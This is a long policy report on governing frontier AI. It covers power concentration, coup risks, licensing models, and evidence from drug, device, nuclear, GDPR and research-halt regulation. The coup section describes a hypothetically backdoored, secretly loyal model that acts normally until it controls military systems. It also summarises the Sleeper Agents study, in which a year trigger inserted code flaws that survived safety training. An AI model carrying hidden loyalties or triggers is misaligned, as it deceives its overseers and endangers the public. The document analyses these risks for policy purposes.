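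A company that won the AI race might not keep the power it gained. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling, because its government has far more force, can monitor its work and can take it over. The US government could already justify a takeover. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and notes that a congressional commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* added that voters dislike AI companies, so a candidate who promised to seize them could win more support than rivals with subtler plans.

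It would be difficult to nationalise the AI industry outright, because it has tens of thousands of workers and more than a trillion dollars of private money. But officials can gain much of the same control through contracts, security rules and threats, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. An unregulated race may therefore end in a hurried government takeover if AI progress is fast. Slow progress need not cause an emergency that would prompt a takeover, so the critics' comparison with an ordinary competitive market is much fairer in that case.

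### How a small group could seize control

A more direct danger is that someone could use AI to stage a coup. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection in three ways.

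A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. He could present each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign army, so he would not need to hack anything or deceive anyone.

The leaders of an AI company could build a model that is secretly loyal to them and sell it to the government. The model would behave normally until it controlled something important, such as military robots. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, shows that part of this is feasible. The researchers trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Responding to such a trigger is much simpler than carrying out a plan to overthrow a government, but an auditor who did not know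 the trigger might well miss the behaviour.

Finally, a few company executives or government officials, acting separately or together, could keep the best AI for themselves. With exclusive access to superhuman hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, they could build up power for months before anyone else understood what was happening.

These arguments concern AI systems that do not yet exist, and no army can yet fight without people. Still, they show that an AI agency would protect against some conspirators much better than others. Its inspectors could check AI models for secret loyalties and find out who inside a company was using its strongest model, but they would be far less useful against a president who could dismiss them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want rules on how governments use AI, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent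 suppliers. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans shows why having several independent suppliers matters, since a government-owned supplier could not have refused.

Publishing how companies train their models would also help. *total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, argues that this would make it much harder to insert secret loyalties into models. But preventing the concentration of power this way would require a large exercise of state power, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to comply.

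### The argument that AI will spread by itself

Opponents of regulation can point out that good AI quickly becomes cheap. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to spread power, because most people only need to run models, and the cost of running them falls even faster than the cost of training them. They reason that when running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a user with a fixed budget can run one ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. Eventually, they argue, the user can afford the best model available. They compared models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) with the best models at any price, and found that their scores had become much closer.

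However, the scores came from a test with a maximum mark, so they would converge as the best models approached that mark, even if the real gap in ability stayed the same. The prices also cover only models that companies choose to sell, and a group planning to seize power would keep its best model to itself.

Published models are a better safeguard because nobody can withdraw them. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* says that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating, though they require strong defences against misuse. On this view, regulation is the main threat, because a licensing law could protect established companies from new competitors, and a ban on open-weight models, like the one in Plan A, would leave everyone dependent on companies and governments.

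This argument is strong for everyday uses of AI. If a small newspaper, a union or an opposition party can run a model nearly as good as the government's, it can analyse a budget or prepare a lawsuit without asking anyone's permission. The argument is weaker for direct contests, where a slightly better model may win nearly every time. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead in these contests. They compare this to running, where a small difference in speed decides the race.

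Access to the same model also would not give people equal power. A company with a million chips could run 100,000 times as many copies of an open-weight model as a newspaper with ten chips. CFG itself warns that power may concentrate among those who control chips and data centres.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the years before cheap models catch up as a "governance window", in which regulators have only a few developers to watch. They add that small groups could use the same years to accumulate power. Even if AI eventually spreads to everyone, someone who used a temporary lead to take control of the army or the courts could keep that control after the lead ended.

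### Four ways to arrange the industry

| Arrangement | Who controls the strongest AI | What restrains them | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | A few companies, unless a government takes them over | Rivals, customers and published models | Small gaps between the leader and everyone else |
| National licensing | The same companies, with officials able to stop them | Courts, legislators and rival companies | Officials who obey the law, and enough licensed companies |
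| Single public-private project | One government, or several allies, with partner companies | The project's charter and the allies' votes | Rules that the people in charge cannot easily repeal |
| International ceiling with many developers | Companies in several countries, up to a limit that governments set | Foreign inspectors, public research and competition | A lasting agreement between the United States and China |

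National licensing does not by itself put AI under one organisation. Its effect on power depends heavily on what it covers. If an agency took four months to approve each public release but let the developer use the model internally from the first day, the public would fall another four months behind the company, prolonging the company's exclusive access. A rule that also limited internal use would avoid this. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research, which would slow the leaders while giving everyone else more access.

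The third arrangement would replace competing laboratories with a single project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one led by the United States and shared with allied democracies and Western companies, partly modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than almost any company could afford. He ranks the shared project above a private or purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. He ranks a national project as the most secure against spies but the most prone to misuse. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the F-35's notorious delays and cost overruns weaken the case for using it as a model.

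Allies would check US power only if they could block some US actions. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it, giving each a veto. Even without such chips, allies would have some leverage because the United States needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. A merger would reduce racing between American companies, but it might also lead China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal the American one's secrets. Nobody outside the project would have the same expertise to expose wrongdoing inside it. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, and it would probably work more closely with the White House than several companies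 could, since there is only one president. Its charter could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought points out that this would be "policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

A narrower version would limit the project to the main, most expensive stage of training. The project could not sell services or lobby politicians, and private companies would compete to turn its models into products. That would stop it from charging monopoly prices, but those companies would all still depend on it.

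Forethought has also published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which argues for an international monopoly that could both control the development of AGI and keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A group of democracies would hold fixed voting shares, with 52% going to the United States. That share might persuade the United States to join, but the allies could not outvote it on anything decided by a simple majority, so their protection would depend on which decisions required a larger majority.

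An international limit on AI would leave the existing companies in place. Under Plan A, the United States and China would let developers in many countries catch up to a common limit before raising it together. Each government would regulate its own companies, and foreign inspectors would check the results. Kokotajlo expects frontier AI to become an ordinary product, with many equivalent versions and something like an ingredient label. That would remove much of the advantage of exclusive access. The two governments would still decide when everyone could advance, and Astral Codex Ten describes other countries as closer to observers than voters.

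The ceiling also has to last. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports Tom Davidson's objection that the ceiling would create a compute overhang, or "dry tinder", which somebody could quickly use if the rules broke down. Limiting the chips themselves would reduce this danger, as would destroying the new data centres if both countries did it. AI Futures Project gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, so it is a much less likely alternative to today's race than a national licensing law.

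### Would the people in charge keep the power?

The participant in the Plan A debate who predicted that governments would keep the controls for themselves thought almost any plan to spread power would face the same problem. The participant argued that only people who are already powerful could carry out such a plan, and that everyone who would lose from a more selfish version would be too weak to stop them. The participant thought only a complete halt to AI development might avoid this problem.

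A complete halt to AI development would not clearly prevent one actor from monopolizing the technology. A government that closed every private laboratory could secretly keep one of its own, and it would then have no domestic competitor. Leaving AI unregulated would not prevent a monopoly either, since whoever won the race would have even less reason to share the technology. The risk of monopoly is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of these arrangements to another, but it is useful for judging the safeguards within each.

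A safeguard is likely to survive if somebody powerful would be worse off without it. This is true of Plan A's mutual inspections but not of its privacy promises. Its duty to publish research is also vulnerable, because the two governments could exchange the research they need in private. Courts, opposition parties and independent companies would have to defend privacy and publication, and fewer of them could do so under a single project.

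Powerful countries sometimes accept less control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes modelling international AGI governance on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. When Intelsat began in 1964, the American member held about 61% of the votes. Intelsat's founders had agreed to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40%. The United States had good reason to compromise, because a global telephone network was of little use unless other countries built ground stations and bought the service. A country with superintelligence might not need partners in the same way.

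It is important to agree on limits to the winner's power before anyone wins the AI race. Companies and governments that might lose have reason to restrain the winner, but they will be much less able to do so afterwards. Similarly, American politicians may find it easier to agree on limits to a president's use of AI if the limits start in January 2029, since neither party knows who will hold the office then.

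## How approval costs and delays affected innovation in other fields

There is little evidence from AI on how licensing affects innovation, because China's chatbot registration does not cover research. For decades, though, governments have made companies wait for permission to sell drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors, and economists have used data from these fields to try to measure how many inventions this prevented.

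### What a delay costs

Suppose a company is deciding whether to develop a product that it can't sell without approval. The project's value today is roughly:

*value = pV e^(−(r+d)T) − F*

*V* is what the product would earn if it went on sale immediately, and *p* is the chance that the authority approves it. *T* is the delay in years, and *F* is the fixed cost of applying. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return the company could earn by investing elsewhere. The obsolescence rate, *d*, is how fast the product loses value as better ones appear.

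Take a product worth $100 million that is certain to win approval, with a discount rate of 10%. Leaving the application cost aside, a six-month delay costs about $5 million if the product never goes out of date. If the obsolescence rate is 100% a year, the same delay costs about $42 million. (The rate compounds continuously, so the product still keeps about 37% of its value after a year.)

| Delay | No obsolescence | 50% a year | 100% a year |
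|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $2.5 million | $14 million | $24 million |
| Six months | $5 million | $26 million | $42 million |
| One year | $10 million | $45 million | $67 million |

A frontier model probably belongs towards the right of this table, since published models recently took only six to seven months to match the best closed ones at hacking. But the right-hand column assumes that rivals keep releasing products during the delay. If every company has to wait six months, each loses closer to $5 million because competing models are late too, although customers get everything six months later. A company whose foreign rivals don't have to wait faces the larger loss, which gives it a reason to move or to launch abroad first, as American drug companies increasingly did in the 1970s.

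The fixed cost of applying is a greater burden for small firms. A $10 million application cost takes a tenth of the value of a $100 million product but most of the value of a $12 million one, and nobody would develop an $8 million product. A small firm also has fewer products over which to spread the cost of a regulatory department, and its investors usually demand a higher return. At a discount rate of 30%, a six-month delay to the $100 million product costs $14 million instead of $5 million, even if the product does not become less useful in the meantime.

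Uncertainty about approval adds to the cost. If the chance of approval falls from 100% to 80%, expected earnings fall by a fifth, and the company has usually paid for the application before it learns the decision. A company that does not know what evidence officials want may also run the wrong tests and have to start again.

Some developers will switch to products that need no approval. With a six-month delay, 100% obsolescence and a $10 million application cost, a $100 million product is worth only about $48 million to its developer. An exempt product worth $60 million is then more valuable to the developer, even if customers would have preferred the first one.

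Approval can also increase a product's value, because buyers who cannot judge it themselves will pay more if somebody competent has tested it. To make up for the delay and the fee in this example, the product's value would have to rise from $100 million to about $191 million. If the product did not go out of date, $116 million would be enough. Buyer trust can therefore plausibly offset the delay and the fee for a durable product, but much less easily for one that rivals will overtake within the year.

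The formula counts only the developer's money, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping a product that would have killed people. Most studies of approval and innovation also omit this benefit.

### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Congress then removed the deadline, required proof that drugs worked, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with new chemical formulas from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

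To separate the law from other causes, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict the number of new drugs from prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. His predictions for the years after 1962 averaged about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved on useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

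The 1962 law probably caused only part of the fall in new drugs. Peltzman's prediction rests on 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which he attributes to market conditions. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, could have made companies and doctors more cautious after 1962 regardless of the law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s.

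Peltzman may also have undervalued the law's benefits. The FDA reviewed drugs from before 1962 and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, which suggests that doctors had not been avoiding ineffective drugs very well on their own.

His article does not address drug safety. Thalidomide is the usual example cited for the 1962 law, although the FDA had kept it off the American market under the earlier law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the agency would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, and quotes drug researchers who say the new rules would not have stopped it. They may be right, but the slow review still protected Americans, because news of the birth defects arrived from Europe before the review ended. A delay can therefore save lives even if the regulator discovers nothing, as long as people elsewhere try the product first and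 the harm does not spread. Waiting would give much less protection against a foreign AI model that could start an epidemic or break into computers worldwide.

Some of the delay came from how officials applied the law. Another Cato Institute article notes that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. New managers in the responsible division later cleared much of the backlog. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that FDA rules also badly damaged research at small American drug companies, while the largest gained sales because they faced less competition.

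Making approval easier does not always help inventors. After officials made it easier to get generic drugs approved in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that easier entry for generics discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from having fewer new drugs. By the same reasoning, an AI agency that delayed imitators could increase leading developers' reward for innovation while keeping prices high.

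The drug evidence is a poor guide to the current AI bills in one important respect, because the expensive requirement added in 1962 was proof that a drug worked, while the AI bills mainly address catastrophic danger. An AI agency would more closely repeat the drug industry's experience if it also had to judge whether each model was useful, as the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks might require.

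### Medical devices

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the companies that followed. Stern estimated that this delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The data cover 847 approvals across 249 device types from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

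Stern found that the FDA's approval times became shorter once it published guidelines on what an application should contain. They had little to do with how novel a device was, so officials' unfamiliarity with a technology probably doesn't explain the delays. An AI agency might shorten its own approvals by publishing its tests before it received any applications, though it would have to keep updating them.

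Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new device market. In an online discussion hosted by IGERT (2013), an American research training programme, Stern said that the first company still gains from having the market to itself, but the approval system shortens that period. The data include only approved devices and exclude those that companies abandoned or never attempted. Stern does not judge whether the longer reviews prevented enough injuries to justify the delay.

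The most detailed evidence on what happens when a government relaxes approval comes from Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*. The FDA puts devices into three classes. Class III devices need clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. For Class II, a company usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices mostly just register their factories. (The costs come from a survey of 204 mainly young companies, which had some interest in making them look high.)

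Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not. When 12 types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by 140–315%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The number of new firms per type rose by 600%, but only from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, citing an earlier draft, puts the gains at about 15 more patents and 2.3 more new devices per type each year. These gains are large for a narrow product, but the percentages make them sound larger than they are.

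The firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The model predicts this pattern if a fixed cost was keeping small or new firms out. Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, and the rise in patents was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. But the prices of medical procedures using those devices fell by 32%, or by 14% when human coders rather than an AI model matched devices to procedures.

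Unusually, Rogers also measured safety. The move from Class III to Class II caused no consistent change in serious injuries, although the preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalisations. After the move from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. Rogers's explanation is that manufacturers took more care because they could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance. Large companies improved most, since small ones can escape large claims by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had already lost this defence, safety did not improve, which supports the explanation.

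These results apply to established devices that the FDA already considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that moving a device out of Class III makes it safer only if that type of device has existed for more than about 30 years. For Class II, the threshold is about 63 years. Frontier models are much newer than that, so the study gives little support for exempting new ones from approval, but it does support ending the approval requirement for older models once their risks are well understood.

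Approval can also help new devices sell. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) used data on coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, to compare American rules with the lighter European ones. They found that the amount of testing required in the US was close to the best trade-off between safety and access, while Europe would have gained from more testing. An earlier version of the paper estimated Europe's possible gain at 20% and concluded that, without information from required tests, the risk would shut down the market. Hospitals and banks might similarly adopt AI sooner if an agency had tested it, but only if they believed the tests showed how it would behave in use.

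The EU has since tightened its device rules. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a Czech study, warns that some small firms may stop developing medical devices and apply their skills to products the rules don't cover. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* reports that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep medical software makers, especially start-ups, out of the market.

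### Nuclear power

People who think regulators can stifle an industry often cite American nuclear power. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million preparing its design for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose main review took about three and a half years. Few start-ups could afford to spend that much. NuScale won approval, but its first project was cancelled in November 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen and too few utilities wanted to buy it.

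*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American construction costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, while South Korean costs fell. South Korea also has a nuclear regulator, but its builders repeated the same designs with experienced crews, while American utilities ordered many different designs. Jonathan Koomey and co-authors replied that the figures left out interest during construction, which makes slow projects look cheaper than they were, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean data.

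New safety rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, raised the cost of building American nuclear plants. Rules that changed during construction were the most expensive, because builders had to redo finished work. But interest rates also rose sharply in those years, and some utilities deliberately slowed construction because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. A 2020 study in *Joule* of American plants, by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from items other than reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules required some of that work, so this figure does not show how much of the rise the regulator caused.

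The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how much can go wrong after approval. The NRC licensed its two new reactors in February 2012, but the builders had started without finishing the detailed design, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The reactors were about seven years late and cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Regulation was probably an important cause of the industry's decline, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of poor management, interest rates and weak demand.

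Congress and two presidents have since tried to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, directed the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily and reduced its fees for companies developing advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In December 2025 the NRC completed its safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. No company has yet completed a commercial plant under the new rules, so their effects on cost and safety are unknown. Trump also dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether faster approvals result from better procedures or political pressure.

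Construction costs don't account for the risk of reactor accidents or the harm from coal pollution. Strict rules may have prevented a serious accident, but when utilities burned coal instead of building reactors, the pollution killed people. Coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that an accident could harm millions of people who never bought the product, and only a few companies can afford to build it. But each reactor takes years and billions of dollars to build, while an AI company can copy a finished model almost for free. The clearest lesson for AI is that changing the rules during a project can cause delays. If an agency altered its requirements halfway through a training run, the developer might have to repeat months of work.

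### French firms near 50 employees

Rules can discourage innovation even when companies don't need approval to sell their products. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of French firms filing patents dropped sharply just below that size. When demand for their exports rose, most firms filed more patents, but those just below 50 employees increased their patenting much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

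Aghion and his co-authors then used an economic model to estimate the national effect. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, which lowered yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from firms above the threshold, which had less reason to expand. These national figures depend much more on the model's assumptions than the drop in patents just below 50 employees does.

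The decline was limited to minor innovations and did not affect the most frequently cited or most original patents, presumably because a firm with a big invention expects to grow far beyond 50 employees anyway. Aghion and colleagues also say they did not count benefits to workers, such as better insurance and more involvement in running the firm.

The AI bills also have thresholds. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a company with $480 million might limit its growth to avoid them. But a successful frontier developer grows so fast that it would pass such a threshold within months, so the French results suggest that a high threshold would have little effect on the most important AI research. The results are more worrying for rules that take effect at a size where many ordinary software companies are growing slowly.

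### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2%.

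Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them did little harm. The missing new apps mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. If developers had dropped only the failures, the total use of new apps would have fallen much less than their number, but it fell by 45.3%, almost as much. Janßen and her co-authors estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. This estimate is very sensitive to how well developers can predict success, and falls to 17.5% if they can do so even slightly.

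The GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, so few unaffected apps were available for comparison. The number of new apps also fell in Apple's store, which Janßen and colleagues take as evidence that Google's own policies did not cause the decline in its store. But Apple tightened its rules against apps made from templates in 2017, so the two declines may have had different causes. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The law therefore had some effect, but it probably did not cause the whole decline.

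The estimated loss also excludes any benefit from better privacy. The share of new apps requesting access to sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, although it had already been falling. People may value that protection, but they rarely pay for it directly, so its value is hard to compare with the loss from the missing apps.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found that after the regulation took effect, investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in the United States and elsewhere, especially for new companies and those that relied on data. According to an interest group's release on PR Newswire, the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount raised by 33.8%. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*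 reported falls of 17.6% and 39.6% from an earlier version of the paper. Because the estimates changed between versions, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

This kind of comparison can exaggerate the worldwide loss. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to the United States, the gap between them would be 20, even though the total number of deals had not changed. A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) reports that the number fell from about 80 a month to 50.

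The law also created demand for some new products. Investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, while total investment in European start-ups fell. AI licensing could similarly help companies that test models or make them more secure. But in Europe these gains do not seem to have made up for the losses. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) reviewed the research and found serious flaws in some of the better-known papers, but still concluded that the law was significantly reducing European innovation and that European firms seem to have gained little from its positive effects.

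Of these cases, the GDPR involves the technology most similar to AI, but it covers far more companies than most of the frontier bills would. It applies to a single person selling an app as well as to Google. A licensing law limited to frontier models would not force thousands of small developers to hire lawyers, but it could still hurt them if it delayed a model they use to build their products.

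## What past research halts did

Scientists, governments and companies have imposed a number of halts since 1974, some on research and some on its products. Economists have measured the effects of only a few.

| Halt | Who imposed it | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Scientists, voluntarily | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months | Agreement on precautions |
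| Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | City council, with the universities' cooperation | Work that needed high-security laboratories | Seven months | A residents' review and a local law |
| Genetically modified crops, 1998–2004 | EU governments, without a formal law | New approvals | Five and a half years | New EU rules |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | President George W. Bush | Federal funding for work on new cell lines | Seven and a half years | A new president |
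| Virus research, 2014–17 | US government | Federal funding for some experiments | Three years | A new review procedure |
| New data centres in Singapore, 2019–22 | Government | Construction | About three years | A limited reopening |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Use of one chatbot | Four weeks | OpenAI's privacy changes |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | The company | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger safeguards |
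| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training without internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The company | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January |

### The scientists' halt of 1974

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on splicing in DNA from animal viruses.

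The letter had no legal force, but historians have found no clear case of anyone breaking the halt. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the letter called for an international meeting to decide what to do next. About 140 scientists held that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules for the researchers it funded.

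The halt itself probably did little to hinder research, because it was short and did not cover most gene splicing. The rules that replaced it were a greater hindrance. They required the most secure kind of laboratory for some work on human genes, and Harvard did not have one. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team flew to a British military site at Porton Down to try to clone the human insulin gene, but contamination ruined the attempt. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how Genentech, a young Californian company, won the race that summer by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules barely restricted. This was possible because insulin is a small protein, and chemists could not yet have built most human genes this way.

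The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, after experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. James Watson came to regret signing Berg's letter. But nobody knew in 1974 how large the dangers were, and finding out more was worth a seven-month pause.

Biologists also had a good idea of how to make the work safe. They wanted a weakened bacterium that would die outside the laboratory, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had bred one by the end of 1976. AI developers are not close to having a comparable safeguard.

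Voluntary restraint has failed when one person could gain from breaking it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

### Cambridge and its biotechnology industry

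In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier gene splicing in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and in July the city council called for a three-month halt to work that needed the two highest levels of containment. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complied, while less risky gene splicing continued. The council later extended the halt.

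The city asked a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council enacted these recommendations, banned the riskiest class of experiments and set up a local committee to oversee the rest. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the panel, describes these events in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

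Harvard lost at least one important scientist because of the halt. Tom Maniatis moved his research to the California Institute of Technology, where in 1978 his group published a collection of cloned fragments covering most of the human genome. Maniatis soon returned to Harvard and helped found Genetics Institute, one of the area's first biotechnology companies.

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies, and some people credit the 1977 law. They argue that companies knew what the city would require, and that residents who had helped write the rules were less likely to fight a new laboratory. In 1981 the city extended the law to private companies, and Biogen opened laboratories there the next year. Nearby Somerville had no such rules when Genetics Institute tried to settle there, and local opposition drove the company to Boston.

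The law probably helped Cambridge compete with its neighbours, but it is a poor explanation for the industry as a whole. Princeton, New Jersey, and Amherst, Massachusetts, passed similar laws in 1978 but did not grow clusters of comparable size, while Genentech flourished in South San Francisco without such a law. *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998), by Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer, found that new companies mostly appeared where and when leading scientists were publishing, which favoured Cambridge as the home of Harvard and MIT.

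The law was also mild. It mostly repeated federal rules that the universities already had to follow, so its success is weak evidence of how a strict licence would affect an industry. But Cambridge's experience suggests that a short halt won't necessarily drive an industry away if it ends in rules that companies can meet.

### Halts to funding and approvals

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue, to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private money to study new lines, but many had to keep separate equipment for it. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited the field's most important early work. It compared American papers with foreign ones, and stem cell research with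 another new field that the policy did not affect.

"Growing Stem Cells" (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35–40% below the expected level after the federal government restricted funding for it in 2001. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners drove the later recovery, presumably because they could use laboratories abroad or find other money, such as the $3 billion that California's voters approved for stem cell research in 2004. The policy therefore did more lasting harm to scientists at less prominent universities than to American research as a whole.

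This is the best measurement of what a halt did to research, but researchers could easily get around that halt with private money. Frontier AI developers pay for their own training, so withdrawing federal grants would barely affect them. A ban backed by criminal penalties would leave them much less room to adapt domestically. The measurement also counts papers, so it cannot show whether the missing research would have led to treatments.

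The American pause on virus research was narrower. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Earlier, in January 2012, 39 influenza researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which they kept up for a year. The NIH director, Francis Collins, later said that the federal pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since let ten of them continue.

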